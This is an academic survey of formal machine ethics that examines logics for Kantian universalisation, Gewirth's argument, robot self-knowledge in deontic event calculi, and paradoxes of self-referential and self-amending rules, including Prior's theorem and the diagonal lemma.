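Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people may act only on maxims that they could also will everyone to act on. A maxim is a personal policy of doing something for a certain purpose. Suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan with a promise to repay that she doesn't intend to keep. To test her maxim, she imagines a world where everyone who wants money to travel does the same. If willing that world involves a contradiction, she must not make the promise.

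Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here. On the logical reading, Karli cannot conceive of her action in the imagined world, because the practice of promising would not exist there. This reading is hard to apply to murder, which does not depend on any practice. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with purposes that all rational agents have by nature. On the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, the action would no longer achieve its purpose, since nobody would believe Karli's promise.

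*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns the practical reading into a logic called FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic). FULL writes a maxim as For(action, purpose), and its operators for "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to maxims instead of actions. The logic can therefore distinguish a surgeon who cuts someone to save a life from an attacker who makes the same cut.

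FULL universalises a maxim by replacing the names in it with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", and anyone named only in the action becomes "someone". Karli's maxim becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". The maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from Karli willing both this universal law and her own maxim, and permissible otherwise.

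Three rules about willing do most of the work:

- Nobody wills both A and ¬A.
- If A → B, whoever wills A also wills B.
- Acting on a maxim implies that the action causes the purpose.

The proof also needs three background facts. Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money (B1), a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it (B2), and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3). The proof then runs:

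1. Karli wills that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise (supposition).
2. She wills that someone makes a false promise (from line 1 and B1).
3. She wills that nobody believes promises (from line 2 and B3).
4. She wills that her own false promise does not cause her to have the money (from line 3 and B2).
5. She wills her maxim (supposition).
6. She wills that her false promise does cause her to have the money (from line 5, by the rule about maxims).

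Lines 4 and 6 violate the first rule about willing, so the maxim is impermissible.

Karli's contradiction differs from the liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether one supposes it true or false. Her contradiction depends on the supposition that she wills certain things, and it disappears if she gives up her maxim. The universal law also describes what people do and does not mention the maxim as a sentence. Olson allows only first-order formulas as purposes, so no maxim can be about its own permissibility.

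The example does not really test universalisation, however. Under B3, a single false promise destroys all trust. By willing her maxim, Karli wills that she makes a false promise, so lines 3 and 4 follow without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". The universal law would be needed if people stopped believing promises only when most were false.

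The second rule about willing causes a more serious problem. The proof applies it to material conditionals that depend on background facts, as Mally's axiom I does. Suppose the surgeon's maxim is "I will cut this patient in order to save her life". It universalises to "everyone who wills to save a patient's life cuts that patient". If the background facts include a nurse who wills to save a patient's life but does not cut that patient, this law is false. A false sentence materially implies every sentence, so a surgeon who wills the law wills both B and ¬B for any B. The maxim then fails the test, although Olson intends it to pass.

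As written, FULL therefore forbids every maxim whose universal law is false in the actual world. Fixing this would require separating facts that would still hold in the imagined world, such as how trust works, from facts that the universal law would change. The rule about willing could then use only the facts that would still hold.

Olson also works through Kant's distinction between two kinds of contradiction. In the false-promise case, the contradiction concerns the maxim's own purpose. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception, and it yields a strict duty not to do the action. A maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have leisure, leads to a contradiction in the will, because everyone needs help at some time to stay alive and nobody can will anything without being alive. The resulting duty is only to help someone at some time. But FULL defines an obligation by keeping the purpose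 and negating the action, so it derives that Karli ought to help someone *in order to have leisure*, which is not the motive Kant had in mind.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) describes an earlier implementation, which adds the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic. It runs in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs step by step. Singh states properties that Kantian ethics should have, and Isabelle searches for a proof or a counterexample. Similar tests could reveal the vacuous universal laws in FULL.

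### The generalization principle

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, propose a similar test of an agent's reasons. They hold that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that those reasons justify it for everyone to whom they apply. Their generalization principle therefore requires an agent's reasons to be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has those reasons acts the same way.

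The main example is a customer who steals a watch because he wants a new one and can get away with stealing it. If every customer with these reasons stole a watch, the shop would lock up the watches and install security systems. He could then no longer get away with it, so one of his reasons would no longer apply. The theft is self-defeating in much the same way as Karli's promise.

In symbols, with C for the reasons and A for the action, agent a's plan is generalizable only if

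◇P(C(a) and A(a) and, for every x, C(x) ⇒ A(x)).

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "a can rationally believe that", and C(x) ⇒ A(x) means that x regards the reasons as justifying the action.

The outcome depends on how the agent describes the reasons. An ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss might use the siren to get through heavy traffic. Few drivers are late for such appointments in heavy traffic, so he could still get away with it if they all did the same. Hooker and Kim reply that he would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children, so his real reason is that being on time is important. They require the most general description that is true to the agent's reasoning. With that description the plan fails, because the city would crack down if every driver in a hurry used the siren.

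FULL has a similar problem. Olson notes that murder might pass the test if the maxim describes it as "destroying a collection of cells", and accepts that choosing the right description may still require moral judgment. FULL also leaves conditions out of maxims, because people could tailor the conditions to get the verdict they want.

The formula is weaker than Hooker and Kim's explanation of it. It is physically possible that everyone accepts the thief's plan but nobody else wants a watch. The shop would then have no reason to add security, so the formula is true and the theft passes. Hooker and Kim mention that many other customers would like a watch, but the formula does not include this. Olson's premise B1, that someone else shares Karli's purpose, supplies the corresponding assumption for FULL.

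A later version by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), makes the formula both necessary and sufficient for a plan to be generalizable. It borrows the notation of modal logic without defining rules of inference or a semantics. People or learning systems must find out whether the formula is true, for instance by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. This approach suits a principle that depends on facts about human behaviour, but a theorem prover cannot use it to check whether the principle is consistent with the rest of a moral code.

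### Gewirth's argument from "I"

Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the moral agent whose reasons matter. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent, simply by acting for purposes, must accept a moral principle. His Principle of Generic Consistency states that an agent must accept that it has rights to freedom and well-being and that all other agents have the same rights. The argument starts in the first person:

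1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in my view.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent who acts for purposes therefore has the same right.

Gewirth claimed that an agent who denies the conclusion of his argument contradicts itself. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) tests the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. Like Singh, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Carmo and Jones's deontic logic.

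The formalisation of Gewirth's argument represents "I" using the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of contexts. A context here consists of an agent and a possible world, and "I" refers to the agent of the context. A sentence counts as valid if it is true in every context at the world of that context. The last step of the argument then becomes ordinary generalisation, because the proof's only assumption about the agent is that it acts for a purpose.

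The other steps need premises about the concepts involved:

| Step | Premise in the formalisation |
|---|---|
| 2 | If an agent acts on a purpose, the purpose is good for that agent |
| 3 | Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose |
| 4 | If a purpose is good for an agent, so is whatever the agent needs for it |
| 5 | If A is possible, then A ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for some agent |
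| 5 | If A ought to be the case, it ought to be that A is possible |
| 5 | Someone interferes with A if and only if A is not actually possible |

Two further premises state that each agent could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them. Carmo and Jones's logic requires both possibilities before it derives an unconditional duty from the conditional one. Another premise states that being a purposive agent is an essential property of anyone who is one. The formalisation defines a right to something as everyone's duty not to interfere with it.

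Isabelle verified the whole proof in less than a second. The model finder Nitpick showed that the premises are consistent by finding a model with one context, one individual and two possible worlds. It also found a counterexample to P → OP in the underlying logic, so a statement can be true without being obligatory. The work revealed premises that Gewirth had not stated, including ones about interference and the step from goodness to duty. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to replace "ought implies can" with "ought implies *ought to* can".

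A machine-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory. The premise connecting goodness to duty is the hardest to accept. An agent might agree that its freedom is necessarily good *for it* and still deny that anyone else ought to protect that freedom. The formal language makes this objection hard to state because its duty operator has no parameter for the agent from whose standpoint the duty holds.

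The premise about interference is an equivalence, but it should hold in one direction only. If someone successfully interferes with a patient's freedom and well-being, she cannot have them. A patient in an irreversible coma cannot have them either, so the premise implies that someone is interfering with her, even if no one is. The proof uses the equivalence to turn the duty that her freedom be possible into a duty not to interfere.

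Nitpick's model also contains only one individual. It proves that the premises are consistent, but not that they remain consistent when a code adds facts about several agents with competing purposes.

According to Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, Kornai (2014) proposed using Gewirth's principle to ensure that a general artificial intelligence respects human rights, on the grounds that it would contradict itself by violating them. The formalisation shows that such a system would first have to accept substantial assumptions, including the step from goodness to duty. If it rejected that step, it could reject the conclusion without contradicting itself.

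### A robot's beliefs about itself

The philosopher John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that that shopper was making a mess, but he could do something about it only when he thought "*I* am making a mess". Similarly, a robot may know that robot 7 ought to bring the medicine without knowing that it is robot 7.

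The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues developed, can represent this difference. It combines a logic of time and change with operators for perception, knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) uses a version with a special term a*, read "a itself", for each agent a. In it, O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, if φ holds, agent a ought to bring about χ, where χ describes an action by a itself.

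One rule derives intentions from duties. If a robot believes φ, believes that it itself ought to do something if φ holds, and does have this duty, then it knows that it itself intends to do the action. A robot that believes robot 7 has this duty, but does not realise that it is robot 7, lacks the second belief, so the rule gives it no intention. The rule works in one direction only, since intending to do something does not create a duty to do it.

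Bello and colleagues illustrate the need for self-knowledge with a robot that ought to help injured comrades. A virus takes over the robot's actions and makes it assault an injured person whenever it intends to help one. Under the robot's theory of intention, anyone who knowingly causes a result intended it, so the robot concludes that it intended both to help and to harm the person, which the researchers call an absurdity. They add a rule that lets the robot count an action as its own only if it formed the intention itself and knows of no other cause. When the virus takes over again, the robot notices that it did not intend the action and shuts itself down.

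*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) claims that its version of the calculus can represent self-referential statements in ways that no other computational logic can. But the term a* refers to an agent, not to a rule or a sentence, so a* alone does not let a rule name itself.

The calculus's developers offer several kinds of evidence that it is consistent. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) state that a duty operator with a built-in condition blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic. This is plausible because the rules printed by Bello and colleagues include no counterpart of axiom K or principle D for duties, so they do not allow the usual derivation of a contradiction from Chisholm's puzzle. But if Jones knew all his duties and knew that he would not operate, the rule about intentions would still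 give him both an intention to operate and an intention to keep quiet about it. This resembles the pragmatic oddity, with intentions in place of duties.

The developers also designed a theorem prover, ShadowProver, to avoid a known source of contradictions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but not that the killer is Moe. If a prover treated "knows" as an ordinary predicate, it could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows that the killer is Moe, which contradicts the premise. ShadowProver replaces each statement about knowledge or belief with a single symbol before it uses ordinary logic, so it cannot make substitutions inside those statements.

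Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the calculus on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley threatens two people. The doctrine of double effect allows harm as a side effect of a good action, but not as a means to a good end. The program allowed diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but rejected pushing someone in front of it. The calculus gave the intended answers in both cases, but this does not rule out a contradiction elsewhere.

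None of this proves that the whole calculus is consistent. Standard deontic logic can be proved consistent from its possible-worlds models, but the calculus's developers reject possible-worlds semantics and define their operators by rules of proof. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) left proofs of their algorithm's soundness and completeness to future work. The algorithm also covers only a fragment of the calculus that omits beliefs about oneself, although they list such beliefs among the requirements for an ethical logic.

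The printed rules show why such a proof matters. Under one rule, a robot that intends to do something perceives itself doing it. Other rules imply that a robot knows whatever it perceives, and that whatever it knows is true. Together they imply that a robot always does what it intends, so the calculus contradicts any report of a failed intention, such as the report that the hijacked robot intended to help but was prevented from doing so.

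Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognise a further limit on what a robot can state about itself. Their test for the doctrine of double effect depends on what the robot's knowledge base can prove, and they define it outside the language of the calculus. An engineer can therefore check that the robot's action passes the test, but the robot may not be able to know this. They hope to express the test in the language, but warn that adding a predicate for provability requires care.

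## Rules that command their own violation or change

The simplest rule that requires its own violation is "do not obey this rule". Suber, in *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law*, calls it the "imperative liar", after the liar paradox. A related problem arises when a legislature uses an amendment clause to replace that same clause.

### Obeying a rule by violating it

Suppose a designer adds "do not obey this rule" to the care robot's code. If obeying a rule means doing what it requires, the robot obeys a rule to lock the door exactly when it locks the door. By the same definition, it obeys the new rule exactly when it does not obey it.

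The best argument for calling this a contradiction is that the same standard of fulfilment works for every other rule. In classical logic, no statement is equivalent to its own negation. The contradiction concerns what the robot does rather than which duties it has, so deleting principle D would not remove it.

Commands are neither true nor false, but "do not obey this rule" still leads to a contradiction if obeying a rule means doing what it requires. A robot that does not obey this rule does exactly what it requires, and so obeys it. By contrast, the order "lock the door and leave it unlocked" is merely unfulfillable, because people understand it and see that nobody can carry it out.

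The case for calling the rule "unfulfillable" is stronger if obeying means setting out to follow it. A robot that has never read the rule does not obey it in this sense and so fulfils it by accident, while a robot that sets out to follow the rule thereby violates it. The rule is then consistent, but it cannot guide anyone, because nobody can fulfil it on purpose.

In a 1969 paper that Bartlett (1992) reprinted in *Reflexivity*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that "do not obey this command" is meaningless and therefore not a command. He claimed that any referring phrase in a meaningful sentence can be replaced with the thing it refers to. Replacing "this command" gives "do not obey the command 'do not obey this command'", which contains the phrase again. The replacement never ends, so it never identifies an action. Ross compared such sentences to a road sign announcing that the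 nearest way to Oxford is "as announced on this board".

Ross objected only to sentences that refer to their own meaning. "Display this rule on every ward" refers to a text, so his objection does not apply to it. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti 2019) reports that philosophers have now almost entirely rejected Ross's general ban. Some self-referential sentences make sense, and similar paradoxes arise among sentences that do not refer to themselves. The ban would also affect useful rules, such as the treaty clauses Suber mentions that send any violation of the treaty to arbitration. These clauses refer to the treaty's own meaning because that meaning determines what counts as a violation.

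A designer who agrees with Ross about the self-violating rule can delete it. A general policy would need a test that rejects the bad rules and keeps the good ones. A theorem that the logician Arthur Prior published in 1961 implies that no test of a rule's wording alone can separate the two exactly.

### Prior's theorem

Prior proved the theorem for any expression that turns one sentence into another, such as "a Cretan says that" or "a schizophrenic fears that". He does not discuss obligation in his paper, also in Bartlett's collection, but "it ought to be that" is the same kind of expression. Applied to obligation, the theorem is that if it ought to be that nothing obligatory is done, then some obligation is fulfilled and some obligation is not.

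Let Q be "for every p, if Op then ¬p", which means that nothing obligatory is the case. The proof assumes OQ:

1. OQ (assumption).
2. Q (supposition).
3. OQ → ¬Q (from line 2, taking Q itself as p).
4. ¬Q (from lines 1 and 3). This contradicts line 2, so the supposition is false and ¬Q holds.
5. For some p, Op and p (from ¬Q: if it is false that nothing obligatory is the case, something obligatory is the case).
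6. OQ and ¬Q (from lines 1 and 4, so Q is an unfulfilled obligation).

There must therefore be at least two obligations, one fulfilled and one not. The proof uses classical logic and general statements about propositions, but no axiom about O, so weakening axiom K or principle D would not affect it.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), extended with such general statements, the result is worse because OQ is inconsistent. SDL makes every logical truth obligatory, so some obligation is always fulfilled and Q is provably false. Necessitation then gives O¬Q, which conflicts with OQ by principle D. A better reading of O for studying the rules a designer actually wrote is "some rule of this code requires that", without adding the rules' logical consequences.

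If a robot's only rule is "violate every rule of this code", then by the theorem it must obey at least one rule in the code. It cannot obey this rule, because doing so would mean violating it, and the code contains no other. The logic therefore implies that no such code exists.

Adding the rule "charge your battery tonight" means that the robot's behaviour determines whether the code can contain its first rule, to violate every rule, without contradiction. If the robot charges its battery, it fulfils the new rule and so violates the first one, and no paradox arises. If it does not, the contradiction returns.

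In a variation that Prior credits to the philosopher Peter Geach, the milder rule "violate at least one rule of this code" has a similar limit. A robot cannot break this rule, since breaking it would fulfil it, so the robot must violate some other rule. If there is no other rule, or if the robot obeys all the others, the code again cannot exist.

The problem can also arise from two codes, neither of which mentions itself. Prior discusses a policeman who testifies that nothing the prisoner says is true, while the prisoner says that something the policeman says is true. Similarly, a day code might contain only the rule "violate every rule of the night code", and a night code only the rule "fulfil some rule of the day code". If the robot fulfils the day rule, it violates the night rule, and so fulfils no day rule. If it violates the day rule, it fulfils the night rule, and so fulfils some day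 rule. The two codes cannot both exist as described, but the logic does not determine which of them is impossible.

### A code that is typed in but does not exist

A designer can write a file whose only line is "violate every rule of this code", and a robot can load it. Prior distinguished between uttering a sentence and saying something by it, so he would have to draw the same distinction between the words in the file and what they require. On this view, the file exists, but its one line requires nothing.

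Prior accepted this conclusion "very unwillingly", because it means that what people can say or think depends on facts they may not know. In his example, Mr. X enters Room 7, believing it is Room 8 and that a man he considers an idiot is in Room 7. At six o'clock he thinks that nothing anyone thinks in Room 7 at that time is true. If nobody thinks anything else there at six, the theorem implies that he is not thinking this, although he could if he were in Room 8.

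Michael Dummett objected that the distinction between words and what they say does not remove the problem. Applying the theorem to the expression "Epimenides utters words which conventionally signify that" limits which words Epimenides can utter. Prior replied that conventions may sometimes fail to make words signify anything. For codes, this means a designer cannot always give a line its meaning by deciding how the robot should read it.

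In a 1964 note on Prior's paper, Nicholas Rescher called such statements "conditionally meaningful". He saw a disadvantage in making a statement's meaning depend on a contingent fact, but thought this might be acceptable if it avoided a ban on all self-reference. J. L. Mackie suggested instead that Mr. X does have the thought, but only "paradoxically". Prior answered that if paradoxical thinking is a kind of thinking, the theorem already excludes it, and that if it is something else, the theorem applies to "paradoxically thinks that" and produces the same puzzle.

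Another response limits what "every" covers. In Bertrand Russell's ramified theory of types, propositions belong to different orders, and a proposition about all propositions of one order belongs to a higher order. Q is therefore not one of the propositions it is about, so line 3 of the proof fails. The single-rule code can then exist, and the robot fulfils its rule automatically because there are no rules of a lower order to violate.

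Prior thought the theory too restrictive, because it forbids any statement about absolutely all propositions just to avoid a few restrictions on what people can say in unusual circumstances. "Obey every rule of this code" would no longer cover itself. Arranging rules in levels is also a general repair for self-reference, with further drawbacks. For a programmer, however, the theory has an advantage that Prior did not consider. A program can check the order of a rule from its text before the robot acts, whereas Prior's solution requires knowing which rules the robot will break.

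### Replacing the amendment clause

Ross's 1969 paper is about laws that govern lawmaking. Parliament's power to pass statutes comes from a constitution, and the power to change the constitution comes from its amendment clause. This chain of authority cannot go on forever, so some rule must have no higher authority behind it. Ross took Denmark's highest rule to be article 88 of the 1953 constitution, which sets the procedure for amendments. He asked whether lawmakers could use article 88 to replace article 88.

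If they can, the new clause is valid because of an argument like this one, where P is the old procedure and Q is now the new procedure:

1. The constitution can change by procedure P, and only by P (article 88).
2. Lawmakers have used P to adopt the clause "the constitution can change by procedure Q, and only by Q".
3. The constitution can therefore change by Q, and only by Q.

Line 3 contradicts line 1. In a valid argument this can happen only if the premises cannot all be true. The argument therefore cannot justify the new clause.

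If lawmakers cannot use article 88 in this way, any change to it is a political fact without a legal basis. Ross rejected this answer too, because Danes would regard any other way of changing article 88 as illegal.

The contradiction depends on the word "only". Suppose that under the old clause a 60 per cent majority is sufficient for an amendment, and under the new one 70 per cent is sufficient. These one-way rules are compatible, but the new one has no effect, since 60 per cent is still enough. To raise the threshold, lawmakers have to remove the old rule.

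According to Ross, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the amendment by arguing that a sentence can meaningfully refer to itself if it also refers to other things, as article 88 does. Ross replied that such a sentence has meaning only where it refers to the other things. Hart also questioned whether the new clause has to be inferred from the old one. Ross answered that lawyers and the public make this inference when they accept an amendment as valid.

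The critics mainly argued that the old clause ceases to be law when the new one takes effect, so the two never apply together. Eugenio Bulygin later developed this reply by treating the constitution as a series of "momentary constitutions", with line 1 describing an earlier one and line 3 a later one. Ratti objects that this reply is circular because it relies on the claim it is meant to support, that the new clause replaces the old. The later constitution contains both clauses and is contradictory unless the new clause repeals the old one or the legal system has a rule that later laws override earlier ones.

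Ross's own solution places an unwritten rule above article 88: obey the authority that article 88 establishes until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. He compared this to parents who tell their children to obey a babysitter until she names someone else. The successor's authority comes from the parents' instruction, which remains in force. Replacing article 88 is then consistent, but no legal procedure can change the unwritten rule.

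### Can a code tolerate the paradox?

Suber (1999), in *Self-Reference in Law*, points out that lawmakers have amended amendment clauses in almost every state that has one, without officials or citizens noticing a contradiction. He prefers to conclude that law can sometimes contain contradictions, as novels can, rather than that all these amendments were invalid.

In a 1946 Ohio case, a doctor stood trial for illegal abortions, and in one instance the only evidence was the patient's testimony. If he was guilty, she was his accomplice, and an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony was not enough to convict. If he was innocent, she was not an accomplice, and her testimony was enough to convict him. The jury convicted him and the appeal court upheld the verdict. Suber observes that the reversals between guilt and innocence go only as far as judges and jurors choose to take them.

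A theorem prover does not stop at a contradiction, and by explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement, it could prove any action permissible. A robot could tolerate the paradox only if its logic rejected explosion or if people decided the disputed cases. Suber uses circular laws, which courts resolve by human decision, to argue that laws are not simply rules like those in software. His defence of legal practice therefore does not extend to a code that a program applies mechanically.

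### Dating the rules of a code

A code that permits its own revision raises Ross's puzzle. Suppose a care robot's code allows changes to itself only with the head nurse's approval. She then approves a replacement code that also requires a doctor's agreement to every change.

It is not enough to record when each rule was adopted. If both rules apply to every day, they still disagree about Wednesday: under Monday's rule the nurse's approval is sufficient for a change, and under the replacement it is not. The code also needs to record the days on which each rule is in force. A succession rule can do this: a rule stays in force the next day unless the current procedure repeals it, and a newly approved rule takes effect the next day. The argument then runs:

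1. On Monday, the code can change with the nurse's approval, and in no other way.
2. On Monday, the nurse approves replacing this rule with one that also requires a doctor's agreement.
3. From Tuesday, the code can change with the approval of both, and in no other way.

Lines 1 and 3 do not contradict each other because they concern different days. More generally, each day's list of rules follows from the previous day's list and the changes approved that day, so no list both contains and lacks the same rule. This requires each change to take effect later than its approval, since otherwise the nurse's rule would be both in force and not in force on Monday. It also requires the code to have a way to choose between incompatible changes approved on the same day.

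Ross considered a similar proposal, in which each clause applies "until by this process it is decided otherwise", and held that the old and new clauses remained incompatible. He was right about undated clauses, but if the clauses are dated, the old one does not cover the days after its replacement and so does not conflict with the new one.

Part of Ross's argument still holds. The succession rule connects Monday's code to Tuesday's, much as his unwritten rule connects one amendment clause to the next. A designer could put the succession rule on the list of revisable rules, but some program would still have to read the list and apply it. Changing that program would mean changing the robot's software from outside the code.

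Adding dates does not solve the problem of "do not obey this rule", because the rule concerns its own fulfilment at the same moment. But a rule is consistent if the robot fulfils it today exactly when it did not fulfil it yesterday. The robot then fulfils the rule on alternate days.

A designer might also want some rules to be permanent, such as a ban on harming patients. Suber compares asking whether a legislature can bind itself to asking whether a deity can create a stone too heavy for her to lift. He concludes that an amendment clause that applies to itself can repeal any earlier limit, so the only thing it cannot do is create a permanent one. Likewise, a code that allows revision of every rule cannot permanently protect any of them. The designer has to exempt the ban on harm from revision at the start, along with any rule that could lift the exemption.

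### A duty to believe what is true

A norm about belief can produce a contradiction without requiring its own violation or change. Many philosophers hold that one ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. In *The Nought Belief Paradox*, Shackel (2014) tests this "truth norm" on the proposition "This proposition ought not to be believed," which he calls Nought Belief.

- If Nought Belief is true, then one ought not to believe it, since that is what it states. By the truth norm, it is not true.
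- If Nought Belief is not true, then by the truth norm one ought not to believe it. Since that is what it states, it is true.

The truth norm combines two one-way norms, and each can be tested separately:

| Norm | Result for Nought Belief |
|---|---|
| If a proposition is true, one ought to believe it | It is false, but one ought to believe it |
| One ought to believe a proposition only if it is true | It is true, and one has no duty to believe it |
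| Both together | Contradiction |

Neither one-way norm leads to a contradiction here, but the first imposes a duty to believe a falsehood. If Nought Belief were true, the first norm would imply that one ought to believe it, which Nought Belief denies. Nought Belief is therefore false, which means that one ought to believe it. The second norm has a milder result, because under it Nought Belief is true and nobody is required to believe it.

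Each norm also faces its own objection. The first seems to require believing trivial truths, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Some defenders reply that it describes an ideal believer, or that it covers only truths that matter to the believer's situation. The second conflicts with the view that people ought to believe whatever they have good evidence for, since good evidence can support a falsehood. This objection matters more in practice for a robot that has to act on incomplete evidence, but it does not involve self-reference.

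The contradiction also depends on what "ought not" means. The argument works if the phrase means that people have no duty to believe the proposition. If it means that they have a duty *not* to believe it, the truth norm and principle D imply only that Nought Belief is false. The contradiction returns if one adds a duty not to believe falsehoods, as many supporters of the truth norm would. Shackel gives both halves of the norm narrow scope. He doubts that wide scope would avoid the paradox but does not claim to have proved this.

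Some philosophers replace truth with knowledge, so that one ought to believe a proposition if and only if one knows it. Suppose a robot knows Nought Belief, which states that the robot ought not to believe Nought Belief. Then Nought Belief is true, so the robot ought not to believe it, and by the knowledge norm the robot does not know it. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot does not know Nought Belief. But if the robot can follow this proof and knows the norm, it can infer that it ought not to believe Nought Belief. It has then proved Nought Belief and therefore knows it.

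This second contradiction arises only if we also assume that the robot knows the norm. Shackel concludes that the knowledge norm might still be true, but that nobody who has followed the argument can know it. A designer could therefore judge a robot's beliefs by the knowledge norm without contradiction, but could not also include the norm in the robot's knowledge and let the robot reason freely about what it knows.

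## Codes that can name their own sentences

The rule "Do not obey this rule" uses the word "this" to refer to itself. Formal languages usually lack such a word, but a code that can name its own sentences and do simple arithmetic can form sentences that refer to themselves without it. Its language contains such sentences even if the designer never writes one. Some principles that are harmless in standard deontic logic (SDL) lead to contradictions when they apply to these sentences.

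### Obligation as a property of sentences

Halbach points out in *On the Benefits of a Reduction of Modal Predicates to Modal Operators* that English has both the adverb "necessarily" and the predicate "is necessary". We can express duty in the same two ways, by saying "it ought to be that the door is locked" or by saying that the sentence "the door is locked" is obligatory.

The operator O of SDL corresponds to the first form. Like the negation sign, it goes in front of a sentence to make a new sentence. An *obligation predicate* corresponds to the second form. It attaches to the name of a sentence, so "A is obligatory" becomes O⌜A⌝, where ⌜A⌝ is a name for A.

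A variable can stand where a name stands, so a code with an obligation predicate can generalise over its own rules. For example, "every rule that the head nurse has approved is obligatory" becomes

for every x, if Approved(x), then O(x).

SDL has no formula for this, because its operator needs a sentence after it. The designer would have to write a separate formula for each rule and add another whenever the nurse approved a new rule. A robot that searches its code for conflicting rules, or reports which rule it broke, needs the same ability to generalise. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, similarly explains that artificial intelligence researchers have liked predicates for knowledge and belief because they let an agent reason more fully about its own reasoning.

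The names of sentences are usually numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every sentence and every proof of a formal system. The logician Graham Priest remarks in Inference (2021) that this is no longer surprising, because computers store programs as numbers too. Facts about sentences then become facts about numbers, and an operation such as replacing a variable in a formula becomes a calculation. A robot that can do arithmetic therefore already has the means to describe its own rules.

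### A sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not obligatory"

The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula φ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence λ such that arithmetic proves λ ↔ φ(⌜λ⌝). In other words, for any property the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property.

Many logicians find the textbook proof opaque. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, makes it easier to follow by first building the sentence in ordinary language. A version for obligation starts from a phrase with a blank:

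> filling the blank in ___ with its own name gives a sentence that is not obligatory

Now put the phrase's own name, which is the phrase in quotation marks, into the blank:

> filling the blank in "filling the blank in ___ with its own name gives a sentence that is not obligatory" with its own name gives a sentence that is not obligatory

Following the instruction in the sentence produces the same sentence, so the sentence describes itself as not obligatory without using the word "this".

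The formal proof follows the same steps. It uses a substitution function, as does the proof in *Elements of Librationism* (2014):

1. Let sub(x) be the function that takes the number of a formula with one variable, replaces the variable with that same number, and returns the number of the resulting sentence. A computer can calculate this function, so arithmetic can represent it.
2. Let η(x) be the formula ¬O(sub(x)).
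3. Let δ be the sentence η(⌜η⌝), which is ¬O(sub(⌜η⌝)) when written out.
4. By the definition of sub, sub(⌜η⌝) is the number of η(⌜η⌝), which is ⌜δ⌝. Arithmetic can prove this.
5. Therefore δ ↔ ¬O⌜δ⌝.

Even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without the principle of mathematical induction, is strong enough for this proof.

The sentence δ concerns a very large number and has nothing to do with patients or doors. It belongs to the language in which the rules are written but is not itself a rule, so the designer cannot delete it from the code. Any principle about duty that covers all sentences of the language therefore applies to δ.

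### Duty to fact, and fact to duty

Two one-way principles are each consistent on their own, even when obligation is a predicate of sentences. The principle O⌜A⌝ → A (whatever is obligatory is the case) holds if nothing is obligatory, and A → O⌜A⌝ (whatever is the case is obligatory) holds if every sentence is obligatory.

The trouble starts when a designer combines O⌜A⌝ → A with necessitation, the rule that whatever the code can prove is obligatory:

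1. O⌜δ⌝ → δ (duty to fact).
2. O⌜δ⌝ → ¬O⌜δ⌝ (from line 1, because δ is equivalent to ¬O⌜δ⌝).
3. ¬O⌜δ⌝ (from line 2).
4. δ (from line 3).
5. O⌜δ⌝ (from line 4, by necessitation).

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 4 on their own are harmless, since they show only that δ is true but not obligatory.

Richard Montague published this result for necessity in 1963. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), he concluded that treating necessity as a predicate means giving up virtually all of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The paper also remarks that self-reference makes predicates with unrestricted necessitation break down extremely easily.

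Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, reports that Walter Dean has since called Montague's use of necessitation contentious. In the case of obligation, one might object because the proof of δ depends on the axiom that duties are always fulfilled. A designer who treats that axiom as a premise, and applies necessitation only to what logic and arithmetic prove without it, can stop at line 4.

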